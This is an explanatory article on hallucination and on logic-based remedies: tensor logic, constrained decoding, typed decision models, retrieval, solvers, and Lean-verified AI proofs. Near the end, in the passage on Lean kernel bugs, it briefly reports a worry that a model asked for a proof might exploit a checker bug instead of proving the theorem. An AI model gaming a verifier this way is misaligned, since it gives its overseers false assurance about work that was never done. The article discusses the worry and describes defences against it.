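The program ranked candidates by graded similarity and applied no threshold, so these figures don't show that tensor logic hallucinates 78% of the time. At most 256 vectors of that length can be at right angles to each other, so 14,541 entities could not meet the condition for exact deduction. The researchers set a temperature of 0.1 in training, but it seems to have scaled the scores of the candidate answers, which would make it more like a language model's temperature than the rule temperature. Many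 of the unseen facts also don't follow from the training facts, so a purely deductive program would have left those questions unanswered.

The two-step test allows a rough comparison with exact logic, though Shah and Zadrozny do not make it. They took both steps of every path from the training facts and told the program which two relations to combine. Given the same facts and relations, Datalog would have returned the right answer unless one of the links on the path was among the 2,000 facts removed. It might also have returned several other entities, since a film can have many actors. The embedded version left the right answer out of its top ten in 48% of cases because its vectors overlap.

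None of the three experiments combined learned embeddings with a rule temperature of zero, the case that Domingos's claim of immunity is about.

### Valid conclusions that are still false

Even a program that meets every condition can state falsehoods, because soundness does not cover the premises.

One false fact can produce many false conclusions. If someone adding to the Bible records entered an unrelated man as a parent of Abraham, the program would apply its rules correctly and deduce that this man was an ancestor of Abraham and of Abraham's 698 descendants, which makes 699 false conclusions. A language model might make the error in some answers and not others, but this program would make it in all of them. But a user could trace any of the 699 back to the same entry and correct them all by deleting it.

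A learned rule can be false even if every fact is true. Suppose a program learns from France, Japan and Egypt, whose capitals are also their largest cities. The rule

Capital(x, y) ← LargestCity(x, y)

fits every example. Applied to Australia, it gives Sydney. Setting T = 0 does nothing to correct this and ensures that the program applies the rule without exception. Domingos suggests learning rules by letting the 0s and 1s become ordinary numbers during training and then, optionally, rounding them back. With a threshold of one half, a rule that training had given a strength of 0.51 would become as absolute as a mathematical truth.

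Rocha and colleagues see an advantage in this way of failing. A wrong rule is wrong in the same way everywhere, so a person who reads it can find the fault, whereas a fitted approximation gets gradually worse with no clear sign of where. That is true of the rule about capitals, which anyone who knows Australia would question, but less true when a rule looks right and one of its terms has the wrong meaning. *CPUNeSy* (2026), a paper on systems that combine neural networks with logic, describes "reasoning shortcuts", in which learned predictions fit the training labels but misrepresent the intended concept. For example, a network trained to recognise parents, using only households where every adult is a parent, might instead learn to detect adults who live with a child. It would then count a lodger in a family's home as a parent, but the grandparent rule would still look correct to anyone who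 read it.

Missing facts cause a different problem. In tensor logic every entry is 0 until something makes it 1, and Domingos specifies that a query with no data and no applicable equation also gets 0. Suppose a hospital's database has no entry for a patient's penicillin allergy because nobody asked. The program returns 0 for "allergic to penicillin", which means only that it couldn't derive an allergy. If the screen displays the 0 as "no" and the patient is allergic, the hospital has a false statement presented as fact, even though every deduction was sound.

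Such gaps are common in the genealogy, which has 1,972 people but only 1,727 parent-child links. Each link gives one child a parent, so at least 245 people have no recorded parent. Genesis describes Adam as having no parents, but nearly all the others in this group had parents who weren't recorded.

Plain Datalog limits the harm from missing entries because its rules cannot contain "not". If a programmer extends the language with a rule that penicillin is safe for anyone who is not allergic, the program will conclude that it is safe for a patient whose allergy was never recorded. A safer design adds a second table for confirmed negatives, such as patients who have tested negative for the allergy. A 0 in both tables then means "unknown", and the program can report it as such. But someone has to collect the negative facts, and most databases contain few of them.

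### The journal's review

The journal *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* rejected Domingos's 2026 manuscript. Pasquale Minervini was the handling editor. The journal publishes its reviews after reaching a decision. One anonymous reviewer rates the technical quality as weak, writes that "None of its claims appear to be novel", and maintains that no revision could fix this. The reviewer also accuses Domingos of knowingly ignoring earlier work.

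The reviewer gives an AI-generated list of 25 earlier systems and lines of research instead of a detailed survey. It includes TensorLog, which had already turned logical rules into matrix operations, and Dyna, a logic language with numerical weights that Jason Eisner and others developed from 2005. Neural Theorem Provers (2017) matched symbols by the similarity of their vectors, much as Domingos's program borrows conclusions. Scallop, a trainable version of Datalog, came with a working compiler, unlike Domingos's proposal.

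The list is AI-generated and needs checking, but its two most important entries are accurate. *CPUNeSy* describes TensorLog in the same way, and credits the 2017 work with replacing exact matching with vector similarity. Domingos's manuscript contrasts tensor logic with Logic Tensor Networks, an earlier system based on fuzzy logic, but cites neither TensorLog nor Dyna. Domingos told Machine Learning Street Talk that people who worked with Einstein summation had no idea it had anything to do with reasoning, a claim that is hard to defend given TensorLog.

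The complaint about credit seems justified, but it hardly affects whether the guarantee holds. If others had already shown that logical rules can run as matrix operations, that part of the proposal is better supported. The reviewer gives no counterexample to the claim about zero temperature and doesn't mention the missing threshold.

One technical point in the list does matter for programs run above temperature zero, because their values may never settle. When a rule uses its own result, a table of 0s and 1s must eventually stop changing because it has a finite number of entries to fill, but real numbers can keep changing. For example, repeatedly replacing x with 2x + 1 gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. A sigmoid keeps the values between 0 and 1, but they can still swing back and forth if some of the weights are negative. Domingos allows a program to stop when it meets "a stopping criterion",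 but this doesn't establish what the numbers mean at that point. The review names Datalog°, an extension of Datalog to other kinds of number, as the theory that would deal with this.

No reply from Domingos appears with the review, and the journal's later decisions include no resubmitted version.

### No measured language model

No published study appears to have trained a language model in tensor logic and measured how often it hallucinates. Domingos gives the equations for a transformer but reports no trained model. He lists a GPU implementation and a wide range of applications as next steps. Shah and Zadrozny leave attention and text modelling to future work.

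A transformer rewritten in tensor logic would be a poor test of the claimed immunity, since it would make the same errors as the original. A proper test would need a program with learned embeddings, stated facts and rules, and a suitable threshold. Researchers would ask it some questions whose answers follow from the facts and some whose answers do not, at several rule temperatures. They would have to count both the false conclusions and the correct ones that disappear as the temperature falls, because a program that derives nothing also makes no errors.

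To answer questions in English, the program would also need something, probably a language model, to translate each question into a query. By Rocha and colleagues' rule, that model would be on the inference path. If the model mistranslated "Who was Abraham's grandfather?" into a query for Abraham's grandchildren, the program could correctly deduce "Jacob" and give the user the wrong answer.

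## Other ways to build logical rules into the network or its output

Tensor logic applies its rules when a user asks a question. Other designs apply rules while the network is training, after it has made its estimates, or as it writes each word. Timing matters because a model can break a rule applied only during training, but not one that a program enforces on every output.

### Rules as a penalty in training

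Logic Tensor Networks, which Badreddine and others described in 2022, make rules part of the score that training optimizes. The network rates the truth of each statement from 0 to 1, and arithmetic replaces the logical connectives. In one common version, "a and b" is a × b, "not a" is 1 − a, and "if a then b" is 1 − a + a × b. Training adjusts the network to fit the data and to bring the truth values of the programmer's rules as close to 1 as possible.

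Suppose a rule says that a country's capital lies in that country. The network rates "Canberra is the capital of Australia" at 0.9 and "Canberra lies in Australia" at 0.6. The rule then scores 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, and the penalty is the shortfall from 1, which is 0.36. Raising the second rating to 1 removes the penalty, but so does lowering the first to 0, even though the first statement is true. A network could also satisfy the rule perfectly while rating the false statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia" at 1, as long as it rated "Sydney lies in Australia" at 1 too.

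Nothing checks the rule after training, so the network may still break it on a new example. Li, Gupta, Mehta and Srikumar tried a penalty of this kind on language in 2019. Their models judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the answer should not change when the sentences swap places. The penalty made the models more consistent but did not guarantee consistency.

### Learning rules and then extracting them

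In differentiable inductive logic programming, which Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette introduced in 2018, the program finds the rules itself. It starts with facts, examples of correct and incorrect conclusions, and a template for what a rule may look like. The program lists every rule that fits the template, gives each a weight, and runs forward chaining with all of them at once. Training then raises the weights of rules whose conclusions match the examples.

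For grandparents, the result might look like this:

| Candidate rule | Weight after training |
|---|---|
| Grandparent(x, z) ← Parent(x, y), Parent(y, z) | 0.97 |
| Grandparent(x, z) ← Parent(x, z) | 0.02 |
| Grandparent(x, z) ← Parent(z, x) | 0.01 |

The programmer keeps the first rule and discards the weights, which leaves an ordinary, readable logic program. Its deductions are exact, but whether the rule is true depends on the examples it was learned from, as with the learned rule that a country's largest city is its capital. If the top two weights had been close, such as 0.5 and 0.4, the extracted program could behave quite differently from the trained one, so it would need testing again.

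Evans and Grefenstette tested the method on 20 small problems, such as telling even numbers from odd ones, and found that it tolerated some mislabelled examples. They allowed at most two conditions per rule to keep the number of candidate rules manageable. They also connected the method to a network that recognises images of digits, but they did not test it on open-ended text, which would first have to be turned into facts.

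### Exact logic with uncertain facts

DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues also introduced in 2018, uses rules that a programmer has written and lets a neural network supply probabilities for the facts. A standard test is adding two handwritten digits. Suppose the network gives the first digit an 80% chance of being a 3 and a 20% chance of being an 8, and the second a 90% chance of being a 5 and a 10% chance of being a 6. The program works out every possible sum:

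| | Second digit is 5 | Second digit is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| First digit is 3 | 8, with probability 0.72 | 9, with probability 0.08 |
| First digit is 8 | 13, with probability 0.18 | 14, with probability 0.02 |

If two combinations gave the same sum, the program would add their probabilities. These calculations are exact, given the network's estimates. But the program still depends on those estimates at inference, so if the first digit was really an untidy 8 that the network misread, the program would give 8 as the most probable sum when the true sum is 13.

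The same calculation also lets the network learn from examples that give only the sum, because the program can work out how each digit's probabilities affected the result. Manhaeve and colleagues also tested the method on language, using short arithmetic word problems. A network read the text and chose the operations, and the program did the arithmetic.

### Output that cannot break a rule

Guy Van den Broeck's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, develops methods that make a network's output always satisfy a stated rule. One method, the semantic probabilistic layer, replaces the last layer of a classifier. Suppose an image classifier treats "bird" and "animal" as independent labels and gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. The probability of "a bird but not an animal" is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The new layer sets this impossible combination to zero for every image and rescales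 the rest, so "bird and animal" rises from 0.3 to 0.43 and becomes the top answer. That answer satisfies the rule, but it would still be false if the picture showed a toy kite.

The group's Ctrl-G does something similar for text. In an example from Van den Broeck's (2025) slides, *Symbolic Reasoning in the Age of Large Language Models*, the task is to write a sentence that contains "frisbee", "caught" and "dog" in that order. GPT-4.1 mini put "dog" before "caught", while Ctrl-G produced "A frisbee is caught by a dog."

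Ctrl-G multiplies two probabilities for each possible next token and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

p(token | rule, text so far) ∝ p(token | text so far) × p(rule | token, text so far)

The first factor is the language model's usual probability for a token. The second is the chance that the finished sentence will obey the rule if that token comes next. The next table uses invented figures for a sentence that so far reads "The frisbee was caught".

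| Next token | Language model | Chance that "dog" will follow | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| by | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.060 | 0.94 |
| in | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.06 |

Greedy decoding alone would have ended the sentence here. The rule makes the full stop impossible, so "by" ranks highest. Unlike sampling temperature, the second factor can change which token ranks highest.

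That factor is hard to compute, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 ways to write the next 20. Van den Broeck's group therefore trains a much simpler model, a hidden Markov model, to imitate the language model. The program combines it with an automaton, which reads the words in order and records how many of the three have appeared. The calculation takes time proportional to n × m × h², where n is the number of future tokens, m is the number of transitions in the automaton and h is the number of hidden states in the simpler model. The group's model has 32,768 hidden states, so this rule takes roughly 150 billion steps for 20 tokens, which a graphics chip can manage.

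The simple model only approximates the language model, and inaccurate estimates can make the sentence sound less natural. The sentence is still guaranteed to follow the rule, because the automaton identifies exactly which tokens would make the rule impossible to satisfy, and those tokens get a probability of zero.

The automaton can accept a false sentence. It would accept both "Frisbees have been caught by a dog" and "No frisbee has ever been caught by a dog", because both contain the three words in the right order, allowing for the plural. The two sentences contradict each other, so one must be false.

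A rule about form can still help when it is related to correctness. One of Van den Broeck's examples is a school problem about buying 16 glasses, where one glass costs $5 and every second glass costs 60% of that. Without a rule, a language model left out the $5 and answered 24. When Ctrl-G required the solution to use every number in the problem, the model calculated that a pair costs $8 and gave the correct answer, 64. But a wrong solution such as "5 + 60 + 16 = 81" would also have met the requirement.

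The group has extended the method to properties that a learned classifier has to judge, such as non-toxicity. The second factor is then an estimate, which makes some tokens less likely but doesn't rule them out. A rule that the sentence must be true would have the same weakness unless someone could supply a complete list of true sentences.

### Spheres that test a syllogism

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two statements about groups, such as "All Greeks are human" and "All humans are mortal". In *Neural Reasoning for Sure Through Constructing Explainable Models*, Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2025) describe a network that represents each group as a sphere. "All Greeks are human" places the Greek sphere inside the human one, and "No Greeks are fish" would keep the Greek and fish spheres apart.

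To test the conclusion that all Greeks are mortal, the network searches for a counterexample. It tries to place the Greek sphere inside the human sphere, and the human sphere inside the mortal sphere, while leaving part of the Greek sphere outside the mortal one. This is impossible, so the conclusion follows. Dong and colleagues prove that their procedure finds a suitable arrangement in a single round if one exists, so a failed search is enough to show that there is no counterexample. The network needs no training data. It correctly sorted all 256 types of syllogism into 24 valid and 232 invalid ones, and got the same result with spheres of nine different dimensions, from 2 to 3,000.

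They then used the network to check two OpenAI models that are now old. The table shows each model's best result, measured by how many of the 256 types it got right with a correct explanation.

| Model | Without feedback | Up to two rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 120 | 151 |
| GPT-4o | 211 | 217 |

Ten rounds of feedback raised GPT-4o's score by only one more, to 218. The sphere network had the right verdict on all 256, but GPT-4o still wrote the final answer, and its answer did not have to follow the correction. Returning the sphere network's verdict directly would have preserved the guarantee.

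As in tensor logic, the guarantee doesn't cover the premises, and something else would have to translate ordinary English into the fixed form the network needs.

### Logical units inside a transformer

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) replaces some units in the transformer's feed-forward layer with logical ones. This layer processes each position separately after the attention step. Each logical unit takes two values between 0 and 1, A and B, and computes either A × B ("A and B") or A × (1 − B) ("A and not B"). For example, if "this is a quotation" has a value of 0.9 and "this is a heading" has a value of 0.2, then "a quotation but not a heading" has a value of 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72.

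In a small language model with 125 million parameters, this version predicted text as well as the standard design but did slightly worse on grammar. During training, most units in all but the earliest layer drifted away from logic and towards using B as a mild adjustment to A. Oskin then added units that carry information forward from earlier words, which recovered much of the lost grammar performance and preserved the logic in later layers. Some of the units became readable grammar detectors, such as those that respond to a comparative like "taller" by raising the probability of "than".

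This makes a few percent of the network easier to read. When Oskin made the whole feed-forward layer logical, training broke down within about 16,000 steps. The main results cover text prediction, grammar and a logic puzzle, none of which tests whether the model's statements are true. There is also little reason to expect this design to make the model much more truthful. The multiplication in each unit is exact, but A and B come from learned numbers. The rest of the network then mixes the results freely, and no stated rule limits what the model can write.

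### One concept per neuron

In September 2026, the University of Toronto's Acceleration Consortium announced a design that "has the potential to eliminate AI hallucinations". Oleksandr Voznyy, who leads the work, blames hallucination on ordinary networks packing many concepts into each neuron. The new design forces each neuron to represent exactly one concept. If the data do not explicitly support a concept, its output shuts off, which Voznyy describes as "physically preventing the model from hallucinating made-up details". The lab is seeking a patent.

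Voznyy argues from this mechanism and gives no measured hallucination rate, so the article's claims about language models are predictions. The applications the Acceleration Consortium describes are scientific, such as diagnosing chronic fatigue syndrome from blood samples and simulating atoms. Datasets in these fields are often small and noisy, so a network that ignores unsupported patterns could be useful there.

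Isolating concepts would not prevent many of the falsehoods that language models state. When a model calls Sydney the capital of Australia, the data support each concept very well, but the model combines them wrongly. When Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper, both the researcher and the paper were real. To block such errors, the network would need to check the connection between concepts, and even then a connection learned from mistaken text would pass. Pure concepts also can't supply a birthday that was missing from the training data. The design might make a model better at declining such questions if its neurons shut off reliably, but this would have to be tested on language.

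### A model that can only choose

TypeSafe AI's Jev produces no text. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) describes it as a model for making quick decisions inside software and writes that it "can't" hallucinate. Diogo Almeida founded the company and previously worked at OpenAI on the research behind ChatGPT.

A program sends Jev some information and one or more questions. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) lists three kinds of question. Jev can choose from up to 255 options, place something on a scale of 2 to 10 described levels, or give the probability that the answer is yes. It returns a probability for every option the program supplied and for nothing else.

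The claim about hallucination rests on that restriction. The developer paddo (2026) reports in *The Thirty-Cent Judge* that "zero hallucination" means the output always matches the required format, and that TypeSafe itself calls the claim "not empirical". Neely (2026) observes in *TypeSafe AI Jev* that the claim is close to true by definition when the set of labels is fixed.

An ordinary language model can also be guaranteed to return a permitted answer. Deußer and colleagues gave each option a one-token code, read the probabilities that the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B assigned to those codes, and ignored every other token. Jev scored higher than Qwen on 27 of 37 datasets, but both always returned a permitted answer. In *Typed Decision Models*, Tang and Zheng (2026) review 28 early papers and find no evidence so far that Jev's kind of output is in itself more accurate than reading option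 probabilities from a comparable language model.

If the options are Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne, Jev can't invent a city, but it can still choose Sydney. The table shows how often Jev chose correctly in Deußer and colleagues' tests, both overall and in the half of each dataset where it was most confident.

| Task | Options | All answers | Most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion expressed in a short message | 6 | 58.5% | 73.3% |
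| Whether one text follows from another | 3 | 73.9% | 86.9% |
| Purpose of a message to a bank | 77 | 79.7% | 96.3% |
| Topic of a sentence, across 205 languages | 7 | 81.5% | 98.2% |

Every wrong answer in the table was a valid option. Some of the errors on emotion may come from the dataset's labels, which were based on hashtags. Jev did much better on easier tasks, scoring 96.5% on whether a film review was positive. TypeSafe's own tests can't show how often Jev is right. According to Tang and Zheng, the tests measure agreement with the average answer of two leading models, so Jev would get full marks if it made the same mistake as both of them.

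A program can use Jev's probabilities to decide which answers to accept and which to send to a person. Across 22 datasets of multiple-choice questions, the typical gap between Jev's stated confidence and its accuracy was about 3 percentage points, though on emotions it was 28. This filtering doesn't always help, because Jev can be confident about something it has no way of working out. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) cites a test in which Jev had to predict the roll of a fair die. It predicted a 1 in all 400 trials, with an average stated probability of 82.9%, and was right 19% of the time.

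Jev can also choose wrongly because the list of options lacks the right answer. If Canberra is missing, every city on the list is wrong. An extra option such as "none of these" lets Jev avoid choosing a wrong city, but it has to recognise when that option applies. One of Deußer and colleagues' tests mixed requests that fitted one of 150 categories with others that fitted none. Jev identified 77.6% of the requests that fitted none and wrongly assigned the rest to a category.

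The names of the options matter too. Tang and Zheng describe an experiment that swapped the names "yes" and "no" but left their written definitions in place, so that "no" carried the definition of "yes". A model that followed the definitions would have done as well as before. Jev's AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.581, not far above chance, although it made no format errors.

Almeida also proposes using Jev to check what language models write. Deußer and colleagues tested how well it judges whether a document supports a claim. Its accuracy was 78.6%, averaged over supported and unsupported claims and over eleven sources of examples, and ranged from 59.8% to 90.6% by source. A program that relied on Jev would let some hallucinations through and block some true statements.

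## Joining a language model to documents, solvers and proof checkers

Developers can also leave the language model unchanged and give work that must be exact to a separate program, such as a search engine, a logic solver or a proof checker. How much this helps depends on which steps the model still does itself.

### Retrieval

Retrieval is the most common arrangement. A program cuts a collection of documents into passages and computes an embedding for each one. When a user asks a question, the program computes an embedding for the question, finds the passages with the most similar embeddings, and adds those passages to the prompt. The model then writes an answer based on them.

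Suppose a customer's kettle stops working 45 days after they bought it, and they ask the shop's chatbot for a refund. The shop gives no refunds after 30 days unless the item is faulty, so this customer should get one. The chatbot's search might find last year's policy, which made no exception for faulty goods. If it finds the current policy, the model might still apply the 30-day limit without the exception, because its training data contained so many policies with a strict limit. Or it might correctly promise the refund but add that the money will arrive within five working days, although the policy gives no date.

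Additions like the last one are hard to spot. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes answers that contain dates, figures and causal links missing from the source, with nothing in the writing to distinguish them. Supplying passages makes such additions rarer but does not eliminate them.

*SoK: Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a survey, cites tests in which legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated up to 33% of the time, contradicting their vendors' claims. It attributes errors like these to passages that are on the right topic but lack the necessary fact, to documents that conflict, and to models' tendency to miss facts in the middle of a long prompt. Fan and colleagues' newer results with web search suggest the problem persists.

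Some systems search several times, using what the model has written so far to decide what to look for next, which can spread an error. If the chatbot wrongly writes that the manufacturer has recalled the kettle, it will next search for recall notices, and the passages it finds may seem to confirm the mistake. Developers sometimes have the model criticise the passages it has retrieved, but according to the survey, this relies on the same fallible judgement.

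Another option is to repair the answer afterwards. A program splits the answer into single claims and compares each with the retrieved passages. It then deletes any unsupported claim, replaces it with text from the source, or has a model rewrite it. In the kettle example, deleting the claim about five working days would leave a correct answer. Rewriting keeps more of the answer than deleting does, but the model may add another unsupported claim. This kind of repair would not catch an answer based on last year's policy, because that answer matches its source.

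None of this resolves Domingos's objection that retrieval leaves out whatever follows from the facts it finds. Suppose one page of the shop's website lists kettles as small appliances, and another gives small appliances a two-year guarantee. Kettles therefore have a two-year guarantee, but no page states this, and a search for "kettle guarantee" may miss the second page because that page doesn't mention kettles. A tensor logic program with both facts and a suitable rule would derive the answer.

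The objection is fair for a single search, but a system that searches repeatedly can read the first page, look up small appliances and combine the two passages, though the model could make a mistake at any step. The deductive program can't use either page until someone has turned the text into facts and rules. Retrieval can use nearly anything people have written, but deduction gets more out of the small part that is already in a formal language.

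### Translating a question into logic

A language model can do this conversion itself by translating the documents and the question into formulas. A solver then works out what follows from them, and the model puts the result into ordinary language. *LOGICPO* (2025) gives the example of Logic-LM, a 2023 system that turned problems into first-order logic or other formal languages and passed them to existing solvers.

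For the kettle, the model has to translate the policy "No refunds after 30 days unless the item is faulty". It also produces two facts from the customer's message:

Late(kettle)

Faulty(kettle)

Suppose the model treats "unless" as if it meant "if", and writes this rule:

For every x, if Late(x) and Faulty(x), then not Refund(x)

To find out whether the customer gets a refund, the solver tries to prove each possible answer by contradiction. For "no refund", it assumes the opposite, Refund(kettle). The kettle is late and faulty, so the rule gives "not Refund(kettle)", which contradicts the assumption and proves "no refund" from the formulas. The solver finds no such proof of "refund", so it returns "no refund". The model then gives the customer the false answer that the policy rules out a refund, even though the solver's deduction is valid.

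Fixing the negation still leaves a gap in the translation. Logic textbooks usually translate "P unless Q" as "if not Q, then P", which leaves open what happens when Q is true. Customers and shops would normally take the policy to mean that late items qualify if they are faulty, and expressing that requires a second rule.

| Translation of the policy | Solver's result for the faulty kettle |
|---|---|
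| If late and faulty, then no refund | No refund |
| If late and not faulty, then no refund | Neither answer follows |
| The second rule, plus: if late and faulty, then refund | Refund |

The solver works correctly in all of these cases. The middle translation is incomplete but fairly harmless, because the chatbot can reply that it has no answer and pass the question to a person. The first is worse, because the customer gets a false answer that appears to be backed by a proof.

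Some translation errors do more harm than others. *LOGICPO* describes syntactic, logical and semantic errors in formulas written by GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. A syntax error, such as a missing bracket, stops the solver, so someone notices it. Inconsistent naming is also common. If the rule uses "ReturnedLate" and the fact uses "Late", the solver treats them as unrelated and usually derives nothing. An error in meaning, like the misread "unless", can go unnoticed. In *LOGICPO*, training open models on 26,000 examples reduced syntax errors and inconsistent names but left other problems.

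*Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs* (2025) reports that Flan-T5-XXL, a Google model from 2022, translated 55% of the test items into first-order logic correctly after training for the task. It reached 70% when given an imperfect list of the names to use in the formulas. Having models reason before translating sometimes made the results worse, because they replaced correct formulas with wrong ones.

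If a policy had ten rules and a model translated each with 70% reliability, the chance of getting all ten right would be about 3%. At 99% per rule, it would be about 90%. Current models are probably much closer to 99% than Flan-T5 was, since some can now write millions of lines of valid formal mathematics. But mathematicians define their terms carefully, so this success may not carry over to a returns policy that never defines "faulty".

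A solver helps more when questions are easier to translate into a formal language. Access to a solver made a large difference on Guo and colleagues' list-swapping puzzles, which are almost formal to begin with. There seem to be few independent measurements of how much solvers help recent models with questions in everyday English. Adding a solver can also make a system less accurate. For example, a system that translates 70% of questions correctly and gets the rest wrong is less accurate than a model that answers 80% correctly by itself.

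Scores on final answers can hide translation errors too. A mistranslated argument may still be correctly judged valid or invalid by luck, and the Flan-T5 study scored only that verdict on one of its test sets. *SoK: Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026) makes a similar criticism of fact-checking benchmarks, which score systems that derive a verdict the same way as those that merely predict it.

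A company can avoid much of the risk by having a person translate its policy into logic once and test the result on cases with known answers, including a faulty item returned late. The model then translates only the customer's question. It can still get that wrong, for instance by recording a kettle as faulty when the customer has only complained about its colour.

### Inventing a proof and checking it

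A solver finds the deduction itself, but a proof checker only accepts or rejects one that the language model has produced. Proof checkers suit problems in advanced mathematics, which are usually far too hard for a solver to settle by searching.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes too many steps to be practical by hand, so mathematicians use software, most often Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. A small program at the centre of Lean, called the kernel, checks every step. New proofs can use the nearly 300,000 theorems in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

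Until recently, people had to write formal proofs themselves. Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, estimates that formalising the proof took about 20 person-years for 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

An unreliable model can produce reliable proofs this way because the checker discards its failures. Suppose one attempt in 100 at some lemma is correct. In 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, and the checker will identify any correct attempt. The failed attempts use computing time but don't put anything false into the proof. Random sampling helps because a model at temperature zero would tend to repeat the same failed attempt unless its prompt changed.

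OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released in October 2026, shows how far this approach can go. The conjecture, due to Subhash Khot, concerns puzzles with many variables and many constraints, where each constraint links two variables so that choosing a value for one fixes the value the other must have. Roughly, the conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the constraints can hold at once from puzzles in which hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The main consequence, Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, is that for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard method of approximation.

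An unreleased OpenAI model found the proof, and the release included a version in Lean. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and that nobody could read the paper without help from AI. The day after the release, Aaronson knew of no human who had understood it. Mathematicians ordinarily have little reason to accept a proof that no expert can follow, but Lean can check each step without anyone understanding the idea behind it.

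The same release also included papers without formal proofs. Of its 722 papers, OpenAI withdrew three within days because of a misplaced minus sign, and none of the three had a Lean proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the Princeton mathematician Mihalis Dafermos found several papers on black holes too vague to contain an identifiable error. According to the repository's notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues".

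### What people still have to check

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement. Whether the formal statement means what the mathematician had in mind is a separate question. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, illustrates this with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

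This statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, just as it would accept "2 + 2 = 5".

Someone would soon notice this mistake, because Lean would not accept a proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone typed the condition as "n ≥ 3 and n < 3", no number would satisfy it, so there could be no counterexample. Lean would accept a very short proof, and a careless reader might think Lean had verified Fermat's Last Theorem.

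A formal statement can also be true and worth proving but weaker than the paper's claim. Buzzard counts 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but someone who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture itself.

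Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, told Quanta that matching the formal statement to the intended one can't happen automatically and "needs human experts to read the Lean code". Reading it may take a minute or many weeks. A statement can depend on long definitions, and Buzzard gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formally proved. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases in the classification. He considers the proof by Axiom's system the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable, since most mistakes in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

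The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026, shows what a full check involves. This famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers had been open since 1859, and the AI-written proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it after four checks:

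1. The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it before the proof existed.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem Alpöge had proved with Mathlib's version.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, all accepted it.

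Only the first check requires people to understand what the mathematics means, and they could manage it because the statement is short and uses standard definitions. Nobody had to read the 17 million lines to know that the theorem is true, though mathematicians will want to read at least some of them to learn why.

The fourth check uses several programs because the kernel is itself software and can contain bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a run of such bugs in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that a model asked for a proof might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen a model do this without being asked to, but still wrote a new checker, con-leche. It comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is consistent, which few mathematicians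 doubt.

Miranda (2026) argues in *Asking the Right Question* that AI supervision in general should follow this division of work, with the verifier checking the answer and a person checking the question.

### Why most facts are out of reach

Mathematics suits this method unusually well because a proof and its subject are both formal. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) calls the difference between a formal model and the world it describes the "model gap". When a checker tests a proof inside a given formal system, that system is the relevant world, so the gap can effectively disappear.

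A program is a formal object, so a proof can show that it meets its specification for every possible input, which testing cannot do. But someone has to write the specification, and it may omit something the developer wants. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list, but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contains exactly the same items as the input.

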